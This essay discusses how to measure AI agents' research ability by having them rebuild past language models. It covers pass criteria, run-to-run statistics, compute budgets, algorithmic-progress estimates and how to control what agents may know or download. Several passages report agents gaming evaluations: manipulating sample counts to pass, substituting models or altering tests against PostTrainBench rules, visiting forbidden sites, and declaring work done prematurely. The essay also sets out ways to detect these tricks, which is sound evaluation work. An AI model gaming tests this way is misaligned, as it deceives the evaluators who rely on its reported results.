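*Reproduction* in science often means repeating a procedure, and an evaluator could ask an agent to do the same. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* comes close to this. It can give the agent a description of the changes behind the next record, ranging from pseudocode to something like a research paper, and the agent has to turn it into working code.

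By this standard, nanochat's models are not reproductions of GPT-2. They encode the position of words differently, use another activation function, and are trained with a newer optimizer (the rule that adjusts the parameters at each step) called Muon. They also have an extra set of embeddings with about 150 million parameters. An evaluator who insisted on the original method would reject them for the changes that make them more efficient. Nobody outside OpenAI could meet a fully strict version of this standard, because OpenAI did not release GPT-2's training data and its paper leaves out the learning rates and the length of training.

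Requiring only that the method match is also too lenient. An agent could implement every component in the GPT-2 paper, stop training too early, and produce a model that hardly works. The evaluator therefore has to require a result as well, and to list the parts of the method that matter. Such a list is practical for OLMo but impossible for GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's method.

A measure of automated AI research should depend more on the result than on the method, because a laboratory that wants a better model has little reason to care whether an agent used the same methods as people did. For base models, a sensible rule is that the agent's model must at least match the target's average benchmark score and must not fall far below the target on any single benchmark. Its loss on general text should be published with the benchmark scores.

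### How large the margin should be

Training a model twice with the same recipe gives slightly different results, whatever score is used. Each run starts from a seed, a number that determines the random initial parameters and sometimes the order of the data. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* points out that even with the same seed, the loss varies slightly between runs because the chips' calculations are not perfectly repeatable.

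nanochat repeated its record recipe of early March seven times and obtained CORE scores of 0.25373, 0.2584, 0.25489, 0.2568, 0.25732, 0.26765 and 0.25119. Four of these beat GPT-2's 0.256525 and three do not. The mean is 0.25714, just above the target, but seven more runs might well put it below.

The spread between runs shows how large a margin the evaluator needs. The standard deviation s of the seven scores is 0.0052. An average of n runs varies less than a single run, by s/√n, which here is 0.0052/√7 or about 0.0020. To be confident that the recipe's long-run average beats the target, the evaluator requires

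mean ≥ target + t · s/√n

where t depends on how often the evaluator is willing to accept a false claim. For seven runs and a 1% error rate, statistical tables give t = 3.14. The margin is then about 0.0062, and the mean has to reach 0.2627. The recipe's actual lead over GPT-2 is a tenth of that margin, so these runs don't establish that it is better. The five runs of nanochat's next record averaged 0.2690 and would pass, provided that they varied about as much as the earlier seven.

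The speedrun also requires significance at the 1% level, and Prime Intellect requires the mean of eight runs to be below 3.27859, which is 0.0014 under the 3.28 target. By the formula above, that margin would let a false claim through one time in a thousand if the standard deviation between runs were about 0.0013. Halving the margin at the same error rate takes four times as many runs. For a target as expensive as GPT-3, an evaluator would probably have to estimate the spread between runs from smaller models.

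The number of runs also has to be fixed in advance. If a recipe's average CORE score over many runs is one standard deviation below GPT-2's, a single run has a 16% chance of passing, but someone who reports only the best of ten runs has an 82% chance. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, some agents manipulated the number of samples to pass the test. Changing the order of the data can also produce a lucky pass. In nanochat, shuffling large blocks of the dataset could improve the result slightly, even though the documents were already in random order.

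With a margin above the target, a model exactly as good as GPT-2 would pass only 1% of the time, so the evaluator is in effect requiring a better model. To find out whether an agent can match GPT-2, it makes more sense to choose a tolerance and require good evidence that the new model is no further below the target than that. With a tolerance of 0.01 on CORE, nanochat's seven runs would pass easily. Some tolerance is also fair because OpenAI's GPT-2 came from a single training run. If results from OpenAI's recipe varied as much as nanochat's, another run could easily have scored 0.005 higher or lower.

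### How often the agent succeeds

Repeated training runs show whether a finished recipe works. The evaluator has to restart the agent from scratch several times to measure how reliably it finds such a recipe, and each attempt can cost far more than one training run.

A few attempts give only a rough estimate of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in seven of eight attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 47% to nearly 100%. If it succeeds in three of three, the interval starts at about 29%, because an agent with that true rate would have about a 2.5% chance of succeeding all three times, which is the cutoff for the lower end of a 95% interval.

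Suppose an agent had rebuilt GPT-2 in seven of eight attempts and GPT-3 in three of three. With a 50% threshold on the observed success rate, the latest model it can reproduce would be GPT-3. A cautious evaluator who required the whole confidence interval to lie above 50% would accept neither model, so the agent would have no score. An agent that never failed would need at least six attempts at a model to satisfy this evaluator, or seventeen if the threshold were 80%. A series of GPT-2 attempts is affordable at the $73 that nanochat's January run cost, at least if the agent doesn't experiment much first. Few evaluators could pay for seventeen attempts at GPT-3.

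The result also depends on whether the evaluator counts every attempt or only the best. An agent that succeeds in 21% of single attempts has an about even chance of succeeding at least once in three. Taking the best of three is a reasonable way to find out what an agent can do, but evaluators should say which method they used when they publish a score.

### A curve in place of a pass mark

A single pass mark throws away much of what the attempts reveal. Six successes in ten count the same as ten in ten, and four in ten count the same as none. An evaluator could instead fit a curve to the results for all the targets and read off the date at which the agent's chance of success falls to 50%. METR calculates its time horizon in this way, with the length of a task where the ladder has a release date. A simple curve of this shape is

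p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₅₀)))

where t is a target's release date, t₅₀ is the date at which success is an even chance, and k determines how steeply the curve falls.

No one has published such a curve for reproducing past models, so the following is an illustration. It uses the results of agent A, the fictional agent whose model came out in July 2026 in the definition of the measure.

| Invented target | Release | Agent A's successes | Fitted chance of success |
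|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | March 2020 | 10 of 10 | 99% |
| Birch | June 2021 | 9 of 10 | 93% |
| Cedar | September 2022 | 6 of 10 | 57% |
| Dogwood | January 2024 | 1 of 10 | 11% |

In the best fit, k is about 1.8 per year and the curve crosses 50% in November 2022, which gives a lag of 44 months, compared with 46 using the pass mark. At 80%, the lag is 53 months with the curve and 61 with the pass mark, so raising the threshold adds 9 months with the curve and 15 with the pass mark. The 50% date is uncertain by roughly plus or minus half a year. One more failure or success at Cedar would shift it slightly, whereas two more failures would have moved the pass-mark result back fifteen months to Birch.

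The curve works well only if the ladder includes targets that the agent usually fails. The fictional agent B reproduced Dogwood, the newest target, in seven of ten attempts. Its curve crosses 50% in the summer of 2024, after Dogwood's release, so that date is an extrapolation.

The curve also assumes that later targets are harder, so release dates would need the same adjustment as for Llama 2, or success could be plotted against the compute needed to train each target. Even then, forty attempts at four targets would give less evidence about other models than attempts at forty targets. If the agent fails at Dogwood every time because it cannot split a model across several machines, further attempts at Dogwood will make the curve look more certain without showing whether the agent could rebuild a different model from the same year.

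## How much compute and time the agent gets

An agent with a thousand chips for a month should be able to rebuild a later model than the same agent with sixteen chips for a day. The evaluator therefore has to limit the compute used for the final training run, for the experiments before it, and for the agent's own inference (running its language model to reason and write code), as well as the wall-clock time from start to finish.

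### Four budgets

The compute limit on the final training run determines how efficient the agent's recipe has to be. If the agent gets as much compute as the original team had, it can copy an old recipe, including its inefficiencies. If it gets a twentieth as much, it needs better methods than that team used. If it gets far less than that, no known recipe would work, so a failure would not be evidence about the agent.

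The agent runs its experiments earlier, training small models to choose its data, architecture and learning rate. The more compute it has for these, the more it can search by trial and error instead of relying on what it already knows. When METR gave agents up to $10,000 each for the NanoGPT speedrun, experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs. METR suspects that much of this spending was inefficient, because the agents always had 32 H100s available. Two of the speedrun's most prolific human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one of them said ideas were the bottleneck.

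A tight limit on experiments would make agents work more like these people did, but it would also hide a difference between agents. Prime Intellect found that stronger models repeated borderline experiments on three seeds, while weaker ones often dropped an idea after one seed. An agent limited to one run per idea could not show this skill.

Inference needs a limit because agents can improve their results by reasoning longer, but too low a limit cuts off promising attempts. METR's harness prompted agents to continue until they had used many tokens, since they often declared the job finished without trying very hard. Prime Intellect compared its agents at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal output tokens. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 led in all three comparisons, so at least the top of the ranking didn't depend on which resource was held equal.

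A deadline matters most when each experiment depends on the result of the one before. Fable 5's best run had closed 41% of the gap to the human speedrun record after one day and 82% after almost nine. Extra chips can partly make up for a shorter deadline. METR noticed that agents able to run experiments in parallel used their inference budget about twice as fast as agents with a single eight-chip machine, and seemed to try slightly more ambitious experiments. But sixteen chips for a day and one chip for sixteen days are different tests, despite equal chip-hours. The agent with one chip has more time to learn from its results, but can't train a model that needs the memory of several chips.

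An evaluator could combine most of these limits into a single sum of money:

cost = P · (F + X) + K

P is the price of an H100-hour, F and X are the H100-hours for the final run and the experiments, and K is the cost of inference. The agent decides how to divide the money, as a human research team would. But the same sum buys more computation each year as chips get cheaper, so results from different years are harder to compare.

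### From parameters and tokens to chip-hours

The rule for training compute (6 × parameters × tokens) has a factor of 6 because each parameter takes part in about six operations per token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen when the model makes its prediction, and about four more happen when the training program works out how to adjust the parameter. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count.

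An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second at the precision normally used for training. Real training runs might achieve 40% of that, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At that rate, one H100-hour is 0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) gives 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and some calculations start from that figure. It is Nvidia's headline number, and it assumes a shortcut for matrices with many zeros that ordinary training doesn't use. Starting from it would make the same budget look twice as large.

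Sixteen H100s running for a day provide 384 H100-hours, or about 5.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. That is enough for about 2,000 runs of the NanoGPT speedrun's March 2026 record or 27 runs of nanochat's. Training GPT-3 took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about 570 times as much, so it would take the same chips more than a year and a half. The usual estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 36,000 times the day's budget, or almost a century on the same chips.

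The GPT-4 figure is consistent with the forum post *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training*, which gives GPT-4's training compute as 68 times GPT-3's. The post also gives GPT-3's training time as 14.8 days on 10,000 of Nvidia's older V100 chips, which means the chips ran at about a fifth of their peak speed. An agent whose training code was equally inefficient would get about half as much compute from its H100s as the 40% figure assumes.

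### Allowing for better methods

Nobody would now need 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP to match GPT-3, because training methods and datasets have improved since 2020. If they improve by a factor g each year, then after y years a developer can reach the same performance with

C_today = C_original / g^y

If the compute needed to train a GPT-3 equivalent falls by a factor of 3 each year (g = 3), six years of progress reduce it by a factor of 729, to 4.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which fits within one day's budget. At g = 1.65, the reduction is only a factor of 20, so the agent would need about 28 times the daily budget. Both rates come from published research.

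The higher rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Ho and colleagues analysed the published results of hundreds of models and estimated that the compute needed for a given performance fell 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or by a factor of 2.83 a year. People often round this to 3, but at 2.83 the GPT-3 equivalent needs 1.1 times the budget, so it doesn't fit.

The lower rate comes from work on GPT-2. According to METR, Parker Whitfill and Hans Gundlach separately estimated that FLOP efficiency has improved by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7 a year since 2019. Gundlach's own figure is 1.61 with the training text held fixed, and around 2.2 with better data and better use of it. The latest controlled estimate is 1.57, from Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026). Patel and Han trained models with recipes and datasets from successive years,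 and 1.57 is the yearly factor by which compute needs fell between the GPT-2 recipe with a dataset imitating GPT-2's and a 2025 recipe and dataset.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Gain over six years | Day's budgets for a GPT-3 equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 2.83 | 514 | 1.1 |
| Gundlach, GPT-2 scale, with data | 2.2 | 113 | 5 |
| Whitfill and Gundlach, GPT-2 scale | 1.6–1.7 | 17–24 | 24–34 |
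| Patel and Han, 2019–2025 | 1.57 | 15 | 38 |

The GPT-2 target offers a rough check. Gundlach assumes that OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2 on about 100 billion tokens, counting repeats, which gives 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, though he thinks this could be off by a factor of three either way. The nanochat record of March 2026 took 14.4 H100-hours, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilization. The compute required therefore fell 43-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. A threefold reduction each year would have cut it to about a quarter of an H100-hour instead of 14.4.

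### Why the estimates differ

Ho and colleagues had to infer progress from models that differed in many ways at once. Studies of this kind credit algorithms with whatever improvement remains after accounting for growth in compute and data. If they underestimate how much extra data helps, they attribute too much to algorithms. Whitfill argues in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) that this has probably happened. For example, if models trained on little data tend to be recorded only when their methods are unusually good, data will look less valuable than it is. His first-pass estimate is that the rate of progress is overstated about ninefold. That would reduce 2.83 times a year to about 1.12, which is hard to reconcile with the GPT-2 results, including his own, so his argument that the rate is overstated is more credible than his estimate of how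 much.

The other main reason is scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the gain from a new method as f(C), where the new method needs C/f(C) FLOP to match what the old one achieves with C FLOP. A small experiment is enough to measure f if it is constant, but will underestimate the gain at large scale if f grows with C.

They compared transformers with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before 2017. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolate a gain of about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. Changes to the transformer since 2017, such as new activation functions and position encodings, gave small gains that hardly varied with scale. They estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012 at 2023 compute levels, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic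 scale, 88% of this comes from two changes: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. The total is sensitive to the extrapolation. It could be anywhere from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold if the gap between the two architectures' scaling exponents were a quarter smaller or larger.

Ho and colleagues had also considered whether improvements changed the scaling exponents, and found the effect negligible in their data. But their models came from many different papers, which makes such an effect hard to separate from other differences between the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared later models with earlier ones of equal ability and also found a very wide range of rates, but it had too few starting models of different sizes to test for scale dependence.

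The rate also depends on the target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) calculated the halving time of the compute needed for a given image-recognition accuracy. It was about 7.7 months for accuracy close to AlexNet's, but about three weeks for the accuracy of the best recent models. An evaluator therefore can't apply one yearly rate to every model from AlexNet to GPT-4.

Most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues found came from the switch to transformers, which doesn't help an agent rebuilding GPT-3, because GPT-3 was already a transformer. The agent can still gain from a better balance between model size and data. By DeepMind's loss formula, a model with about 15 billion parameters trained on 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3's predicted loss with a third of the compute. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from other changes to the transformer, including mixture-of-experts,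 at 2.6 times, and the gain from better data at up to 3 times. If better data gives the full 3 times, the three gains multiply to about 23, and rebuilding GPT-3 would take 25 times the day's budget.

That is close to the result for 1.65 times a year, but it could be too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies in which mixture-of-experts saves far more compute as models grow. One found a gain of 7 times at 10²² FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues assume 2. With the higher gain, the agent would need about 7 budgets. The forum post's central estimate, which its author calls very uncertain, is a 170-fold saving since GPT-3, which means the agent would need between 3 and 4 budgets. On all of these estimates, the day's budget is probably too small to train a GPT-3 equivalent, but a month on the same sixteen chips might be enough.

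### Three ways to set the budget

The simplest rule is to give the agent as much compute as the original developers used for their final run. This makes the comparison with the human team easy to understand, and the agent can use efficiency gains since then to make up for mistakes. If efficiency improves 1.65 times a year, GPT-3's original compute would be enough to train about 20 GPT-3 equivalents, but GPT-4's would be enough for only about 6 GPT-4 equivalents. This surplus grows every year as people publish better methods, so an agent could reproduce an old model in 2028 that an equally skilled agent failed to reproduce in 2026. The rule also leaves out the compute used for the original team's experiments, which developers rarely disclose.

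A fixed budget for every target costs less and makes results easier to compare. But even a perfect agent would then fall further behind. Suppose that the compute behind leading models grows by a factor r each year, while methods improve by a factor g. The release date of the latest model that a perfect agent could afford to rebuild then advances each year by

ln g / (ln r + ln g)

Gundlach and colleagues cite growth in training compute of 4.1 times a year for notable models. With g = 1.65, the formula gives 0.26, so the latest model within the compute budget advances by about three months each year and the lag grows by about nine months. With g = 3, the model advances by about five months and the lag grows by about seven months. An evaluator who saw the lag growing might conclude that agents were getting worse at research compared with people, even if the agents had performed flawlessly throughout.

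The problem may be worse if most new methods only help at large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, C) · C, where A is the quality of the algorithms and C is training compute. If C stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further has no effect. In this case, the latest model that can be reproduced on a fixed budget would eventually stop advancing.

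An evaluator could instead lower each target's budget as methods improve:

Bᵢ(T) = Cᵢ / g^(T − tᵢ)

Here Cᵢ is the original compute for target i, tᵢ is its release date, and T is the date of the test. The agent has to work about as efficiently as the best current developers, so better public methods no longer make old targets easier. The trend then reflects the agent's skill more closely, if g is right. The table gives the budgets in H100-hours for a final run in autumn 2026.

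| Target | Original compute | Fixed budget | Falling budget, g = 1.65 | Falling budget, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 625 | 384 | 19 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3 | 219,000 | 384 | 10,800 | 300 |
| GPT-4 | 13.9 million | 384 | 2.4 million | 297,000 |

For GPT-3, the two falling budgets differ by a factor of 36. An agent that needed 5,000 H100-hours would be well within the larger budget but far over the smaller one. At g = 3, the GPT-2 budget is so small that no known recipe would succeed. The evaluator can avoid estimating g for GPT-2 by basing the budget on the current nanochat record, perhaps allowing the agent twice as much, but GPT-3 has no comparable public contest.

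A fixed budget is the most practical choice for most evaluators, as long as they publish the latest target that a known human recipe could reach with the same resources. Readers can then tell whether the agent fell short of that target or was limited by compute. Evaluators should state the budget in FLOP or H100-hours as well as in money. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's estimate that the cost of training GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, a factor of about 2.5 a year. Part of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, so a fixed sum of money buys a later model each year even without better methods.

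### Cheaper substitutes for the expensive targets

An agent could use small models to forecast the result of a run too large for its compute budget, as Marin did for its largest Delphi model. Four runs from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP would take about 30 H100-hours in total. METR mentions such small runs as a cheap way to check pre-training methods that might otherwise take millions of dollars of training to evaluate. Marin's forecast was accurate, so the method can work well when the recipe stays the same as the model grows.

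But the step from 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to GPT-3 is a factor of about 10,000, compared with Marin's 300. Over that step, an error of only 5% in the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured for modern transformers would make the estimate of the compute needed wrong by a factor of about 1.6. The curve can also be wrong in more than its exponent. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI used experiments with fairly small models to work out how to divide compute between model size and data. Their rule put too much into size. By the formula in Gundlach and colleagues' paper, following it takes about 1.2 times the necessary compute at 10²⁰ FLOP but 11 times at GPT-3's scale. (GPT-3 itself was smaller than the rule recommends, so it used only about three times the necessary compute.) An evaluator who had compared this rule with a better one at 10²⁰ FLOP would have seen little difference.

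Small runs can also overstate what an agent can do. Gundlach reports that Keller Jordan, who founded the NanoGPT speedrun, doesn't expect some of its innovations to work on larger models. Small runs also don't test whether the agent can split a model across hundreds of chips or recover when one fails. They are good evidence that an agent can choose a sensible recipe, but weak evidence that it could carry out the full run.

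Another substitute is to test each part of the job separately, for example by having the agent filter a dataset, tune an optimizer, write code for training on several machines and repair a failing run. Each test takes little enough compute and time to repeat many times, and a failure shows exactly what the agent can't do. The parts can also be tested at the scale where they matter. An hour on 500 chips is enough to find out whether the parallel code works, without doing the rest of the training run.

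However, gains measured separately are hard to combine into a total. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and multiplying the gains predicted a total of 21.7 times, but the improvements together gave only 7.9 times. Patel and Han found gains of 12.0 times from better data and 3.7 times from better model recipes, which would multiply to 44 times, but the joint gain was about 15 times. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem by testing improvements together in small models, where those that should help at any scale gave a total gain of up to 3.5 times.

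Changes can also work better together than they do separately. In Prime Intellect's experiments, Fable 5 made progress by testing changes in pairs, where each change was harmful alone but the two were useful together. Separate tests would have rejected both. An evaluator who uses component tests should therefore also have the agent build at least one small model from start to finish.

The cheapest option is to have the agent write a detailed plan for training, say, a GPT-4 equivalent and ask experts to grade it. This needs almost no chips and covers targets that hardly anyone could afford to rebuild. Experts can reject a plan that needs more memory than the chips have, and they can notice things that a score doesn't measure. When METR asked the speedrun's maintainer to review its agents' changes, the maintainer turned down one that saved about half a percent of the training time by freezing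 part of the model just before it reached the target loss. The trick was too closely fitted to that contest to be of much use elsewhere.

Experts are poor at predicting which ideas will work. The speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Prime Intellect describes a change that looked clearly better on paper and would probably have fooled a grader. The optimizer Muon uses a short calculation to make each update stretch a matrix about equally in every direction. Kimi K3 found coefficients that made this almost exact, with stretching factors within 0.1% of 1, whereas the standard coefficients let them range from 0.68 to 1.13. But when Kimi K3 trained a model with the new coefficients, the loss was slightly worse, at 3.2890 instead of 3.2868.

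A graded plan is therefore useful for ruling agents out, since an agent that can't write a credible plan for GPT-4 is unlikely to build it, but a good plan shouldn't count as a reproduction. Of the three substitutes, small runs are closest to the real test, because the agent has to produce working models and the evaluator can check its forecast against a larger run whenever someone pays for one.

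### Who could pay for the full test

Karpathy's $73 run cost about $3 per H100-hour. At that price, one final run with GPT-3's original compute would cost about $660,000, and one with GPT-4's about $42 million. Methods have improved by a factor of 1.65 a year, which would lower these costs to about $33,000 and $7 million.

A cautious evaluator would need at least six attempts at each target. For GPT-3, six final runs would cost about $200,000 with current methods or $4 million with the original compute. For GPT-4, they would cost about $43 million with current methods or $250 million with the original compute. These figures exclude experiments and inference. If the agent may spend as much on experiments as on the final run, the training cost doubles.

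A university group could pay for repeated attempts at GPT-2, and a well-funded research organisation or government institute could probably do the same for GPT-3 with current methods. Only large AI developers, cloud companies and governments could pay for six attempts at GPT-4. Many of those companies also sell the agents or the chips, so they have an interest in the result. An outside evaluator could reduce this conflict of interest by setting the budget, success criterion and number of attempts in advance and inspecting the complete logs, while the company supplies the chips.

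## What the agent may know, copy and download

The recipes for the earliest targets are public, and developers trained the agents' models on them. Papers, code and tutorials about GPT-2 have been on the web for years, so the training text of any recent language model describes GPT-2's architecture, its settings and the mistakes people made when copying it. An agent's score for rebuilding GPT-2 therefore doesn't show how much of the work was research rather than recall.

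The task's difficulty depends on what the agent starts with. If it is allowed to run code that somebody else wrote, reproducing the smallest GPT-2 takes very little skill, because an agent with internet access only has to download Karpathy's llm.c and run it. The agent may instead have to write the code itself from a description, such as the GPT-2 paper, or find the method knowing only that the goal is a better language model.

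Finding a method is different from carrying one out. In *gpt 2*, the blogger dynomight asks why nobody built GPT-2 in 2005 and answers that it came out of a loop in which cheaper computing allowed more experiments, and promising results attracted more people, money and ideas. The moon landing was different, because its planners basically knew in 1961 what had to happen. An agent working from the GPT-2 paper is in the planners' position. It still has a lot to get right, but it doesn't have to find the method.

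Agents also seem to be worst at the searching. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Building AlphaGo from scratch*, the researcher Eric Jang describes rebuilding DeepMind's Go program with modern AI tools, including an automated research loop. According to the episode's introduction, language models already implement experiments, run them and tune settings fairly well, but they still struggle to choose the next question and get out of dead ends. A published recipe helps an agent most with this weaker side of its work, because the recipe has already settled most of those questions.

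### How benchmarks control the information

CORE-Bench gives agents a paper's own code, which they must get running to reproduce the results. The best score on its hardest tasks rose from 21% in 2024 to 78% with a model from late 2025, according to the review *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026). The maintainers' page, *CORE-Bench Hard*, now declares the benchmark solved, after Claude Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code than in the harness the maintainers had been using. Running existing code is therefore no longer a very useful measure of how good an agent is.

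In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) introduce AutoExperiment, a benchmark in which the evaluator can choose how much of the code to withhold. They took four machine-learning papers that other people had already replicated and picked out 85 functions that the experiments needed, averaging 26 lines each. For each task they delete one or more of these functions. The agent receives the remaining code, the command that runs the experiment, and the paper with its numerical results removed so that the agent can't copy them. It has 30 minutes and $1 of inference to write the missing code and run the experiment. It passes if every result is within 5% of what the original code gives.

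Success fell sharply when a second function was missing. The third column of the table shows the success rate we would expect if an agent's chance of writing one function correctly didn't depend on whether another was also missing.

| Model | One function missing | Two missing, if independent | Two missing, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.5% | 13.3% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 35.3% | 12.5% | 8.5% |
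| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31.8% | 10.1% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.1% | 7.3% | 2.1% |

The multiplication predicts most of the drop that Kim and colleagues call precipitous. They used 94 tasks with two functions missing, so the rest of the drop could be chance for every model except perhaps GPT-4o mini. With five functions missing, most models almost never passed, and even the best of them would be expected to pass only about 0.6% of the time if success on each function were independent. The results show how quickly small failure rates add up, but not that an agent gets worse at each function as more code is removed. One of the four papers has 23 removable functions, and an agent that wrote each correctly 90% of the time would get all 23 right in only 9% of attempts.

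When one function was missing from the code, the GPT-4o agent passed 35.3% of tasks with the paper and 34.1% without it. Kim and colleagues found that agents could often infer the missing function from the surrounding code. When four functions were missing, agents without the paper failed every time. An evaluator who withholds a paper but leaves most of the code in place is therefore withholding very little information.

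*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asks agents to replicate from scratch the experiments in 20 papers from a 2024 machine-learning conference. The agent gets the paper and a note in which the original researchers clear up ambiguities, but it may not look at their code or at anyone else's replication. A ladder would need a similar note for the details missing from GPT-2's paper, unless the evaluator also wants to test how well the agent guesses them.

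PaperBench grades each attempt with a rubric co-written by one of the paper's researchers. The rubric is a tree that divides the paper's main contributions into smaller and smaller requirements, until an expert could check each one in under 15 minutes. The rubrics for the 20 papers contain 8,316 of these requirements in total. Some cover whether the code looks right, others whether it ran, and others whether the results match. A language model marks each requirement as met or not met, and the score is a weighted average of these marks, calculated up the tree. The agent never sees the rubric. Because correct code earns credit even if it produces no results, an attempt could score 40% without reproducing any of the paper's results.

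In 2025 the best agent in the main test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 21.0%, and OpenAI's o1 scored 13.2%. Most models stopped early, saying they had finished or were stuck. When the evaluators changed the harness so that agents couldn't stop and had to work step by step, o1 rose to 24.4% but Claude fell to 16.1%. On three of the papers, o1 scored 26.6%, while the best of three attempts by people who had or were studying for PhDs in machine learning scored 41.4% after 48 hours of work. These people could use ChatGPT and similar assistants.

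It is hard to say how much agents have improved at PaperBench since then. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, from September 2026, found no later results for the comparison with people. The *PaperBench* page on the aggregator LLM Stats lists one model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, at 63.5%, but doesn't state which version of the test produced the figure. The version matters because PaperBench also has a cheaper one that grades only the code. With the same harness, o1 scored 43.4% on that version and 24.4% on the full one. A newer benchmark, *PAPERBENCHX* (2026), has its own set of 93 tasks in several sciences. GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score there, 59%, but it passed 90%, the mark for full reproduction, on only 13 tasks. The ladder counts only completed reproductions, so the 13 tasks are a better guide than the 59% to how an agent would do on it.

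Other benchmarks give the agent less than a full paper. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark varies how detailed its hints are. *NatureBench* (2026) describes FIRE-Bench as giving the agent only a high-level question from a machine-learning paper and requiring it to rediscover the finding. That comes closest to having no recipe, but the question is still a large hint because whoever chose it knew it had an answer.

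### Unfair help, and how to catch it

No rule can stop an agent from using a recipe that its model memorised, even if the evaluator forbids it to open the paper. Starace and colleagues thought the models they tested had probably not learned solutions to the 2024 papers in their benchmark, because the papers were so recent, but warned that later models might. Developers have since trained several generations of models on newer text. Today's models have almost certainly memorised the recipe for GPT-2.

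An evaluator can at least estimate how much the agent remembers. One way is to switch off the model's tools and ask it for the target's settings. The evaluator can also test whether the agent depends on those settings by changing the task so that they no longer work well, for instance by supplying a tokenizer with a much smaller vocabulary or chips with less memory. An agent that understands the recipe should adapt it, whereas one that is reciting will probably use the published settings anyway.

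An agent that remembers only which ideas worked in the NanoGPT speedrun could skip nearly all the work people put into it, even if it has to write all the code itself. METR estimated that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% speedup, mostly on ideas that failed, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

Internet access is easier to control, because the evaluator can disconnect the machine. PaperBench leaves it connected so that agents can install software, but gives each paper a list of forbidden sites. A program searches the agents' logs for those addresses, and a person reviews every hit. Across 646 runs this turned up 10 breaches, and each of those runs scored zero. The search would miss an agent that found the same code at an address not on the list. Agents can also get code from the software libraries they install. Hugging Face's Transformers library, for example,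 includes a working implementation of GPT-2, so an agent that installs it has the architecture without visiting a forbidden site. A disconnected machine with an approved set of libraries is safer, though someone has to check the libraries.

An agent could also submit downloaded weights or start its training from them. PostTrainBench's rules, as Clark summarises them, forbid agents to substitute a different model, train on the test data or alter the test, but some agents broke the rules. Repeating the training from the start is the best check. PaperBench already reruns each submission on a clean machine, which exposes results that the agent typed in rather than computed.

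For a large target, repeating the whole run would double the training compute, but the evaluator can repeat parts of it. GPT-2's tokenizer has 50,257 tokens. A model with random parameters gives them all roughly equal probabilities, so its loss should start near ln 50,257, or about 10.8. A loss that starts at 4 means the model had already been trained. To check later stages, the evaluator can pick a few saved checkpoints at random, repeat the training from each one to the next, and compare the results with the checkpoints the agent submitted.

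Training text from newer models is the hardest help to exclude. If everyone has to use the same dataset, as in the NanoGPT speedrun, the evaluator only has to check that the files haven't changed. But if agents may choose their own text, as in nanochat, nobody can reliably identify which pages a language model wrote. Newer models also help to select text that people wrote. FineWeb-Edu, a popular subset of FineWeb, was selected by a filter trained on Llama 3's ratings of how educational a sample of pages was, so a model trained on it benefits from Llama 3 even if people wrote every page. To exclude this help, the evaluator would have to restrict agents to datasets from before the target's release, which for GPT-3 rules out almost every dataset now in use.

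Even that would not be enough, because the agent is itself a newer model and can write training text during its run. This would be visible in the logs, but whether it is cheating is a matter of judgement. Writing good examples is part of a researcher's job, and the agent does it without outside help. But the examples may also pass on abilities that the agent has only because other people built a much better model than the target.

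### GPT-2 with a newer model's help

An experiment that Hugh Zhang reported in June 2026 shows how much later knowledge can improve an old model. He trained GPT-2 on examples of reasoning from a newer model and then used reinforcement learning. It scored 24% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. According to Zhang, this equals the score of a 12-billion-parameter GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task. The largest GPT-2 has an eighth as many parameters.

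The score is fairly precise. GSM8K's test has about 1,300 problems, so the chance involved in choosing them makes the score uncertain by a little over two percentage points either way. If success meant matching this version of GPT-3 on GSM8K, GPT-2 would pass, and an agent that did the same work would reach a 2020 target instead of a 2019 one.

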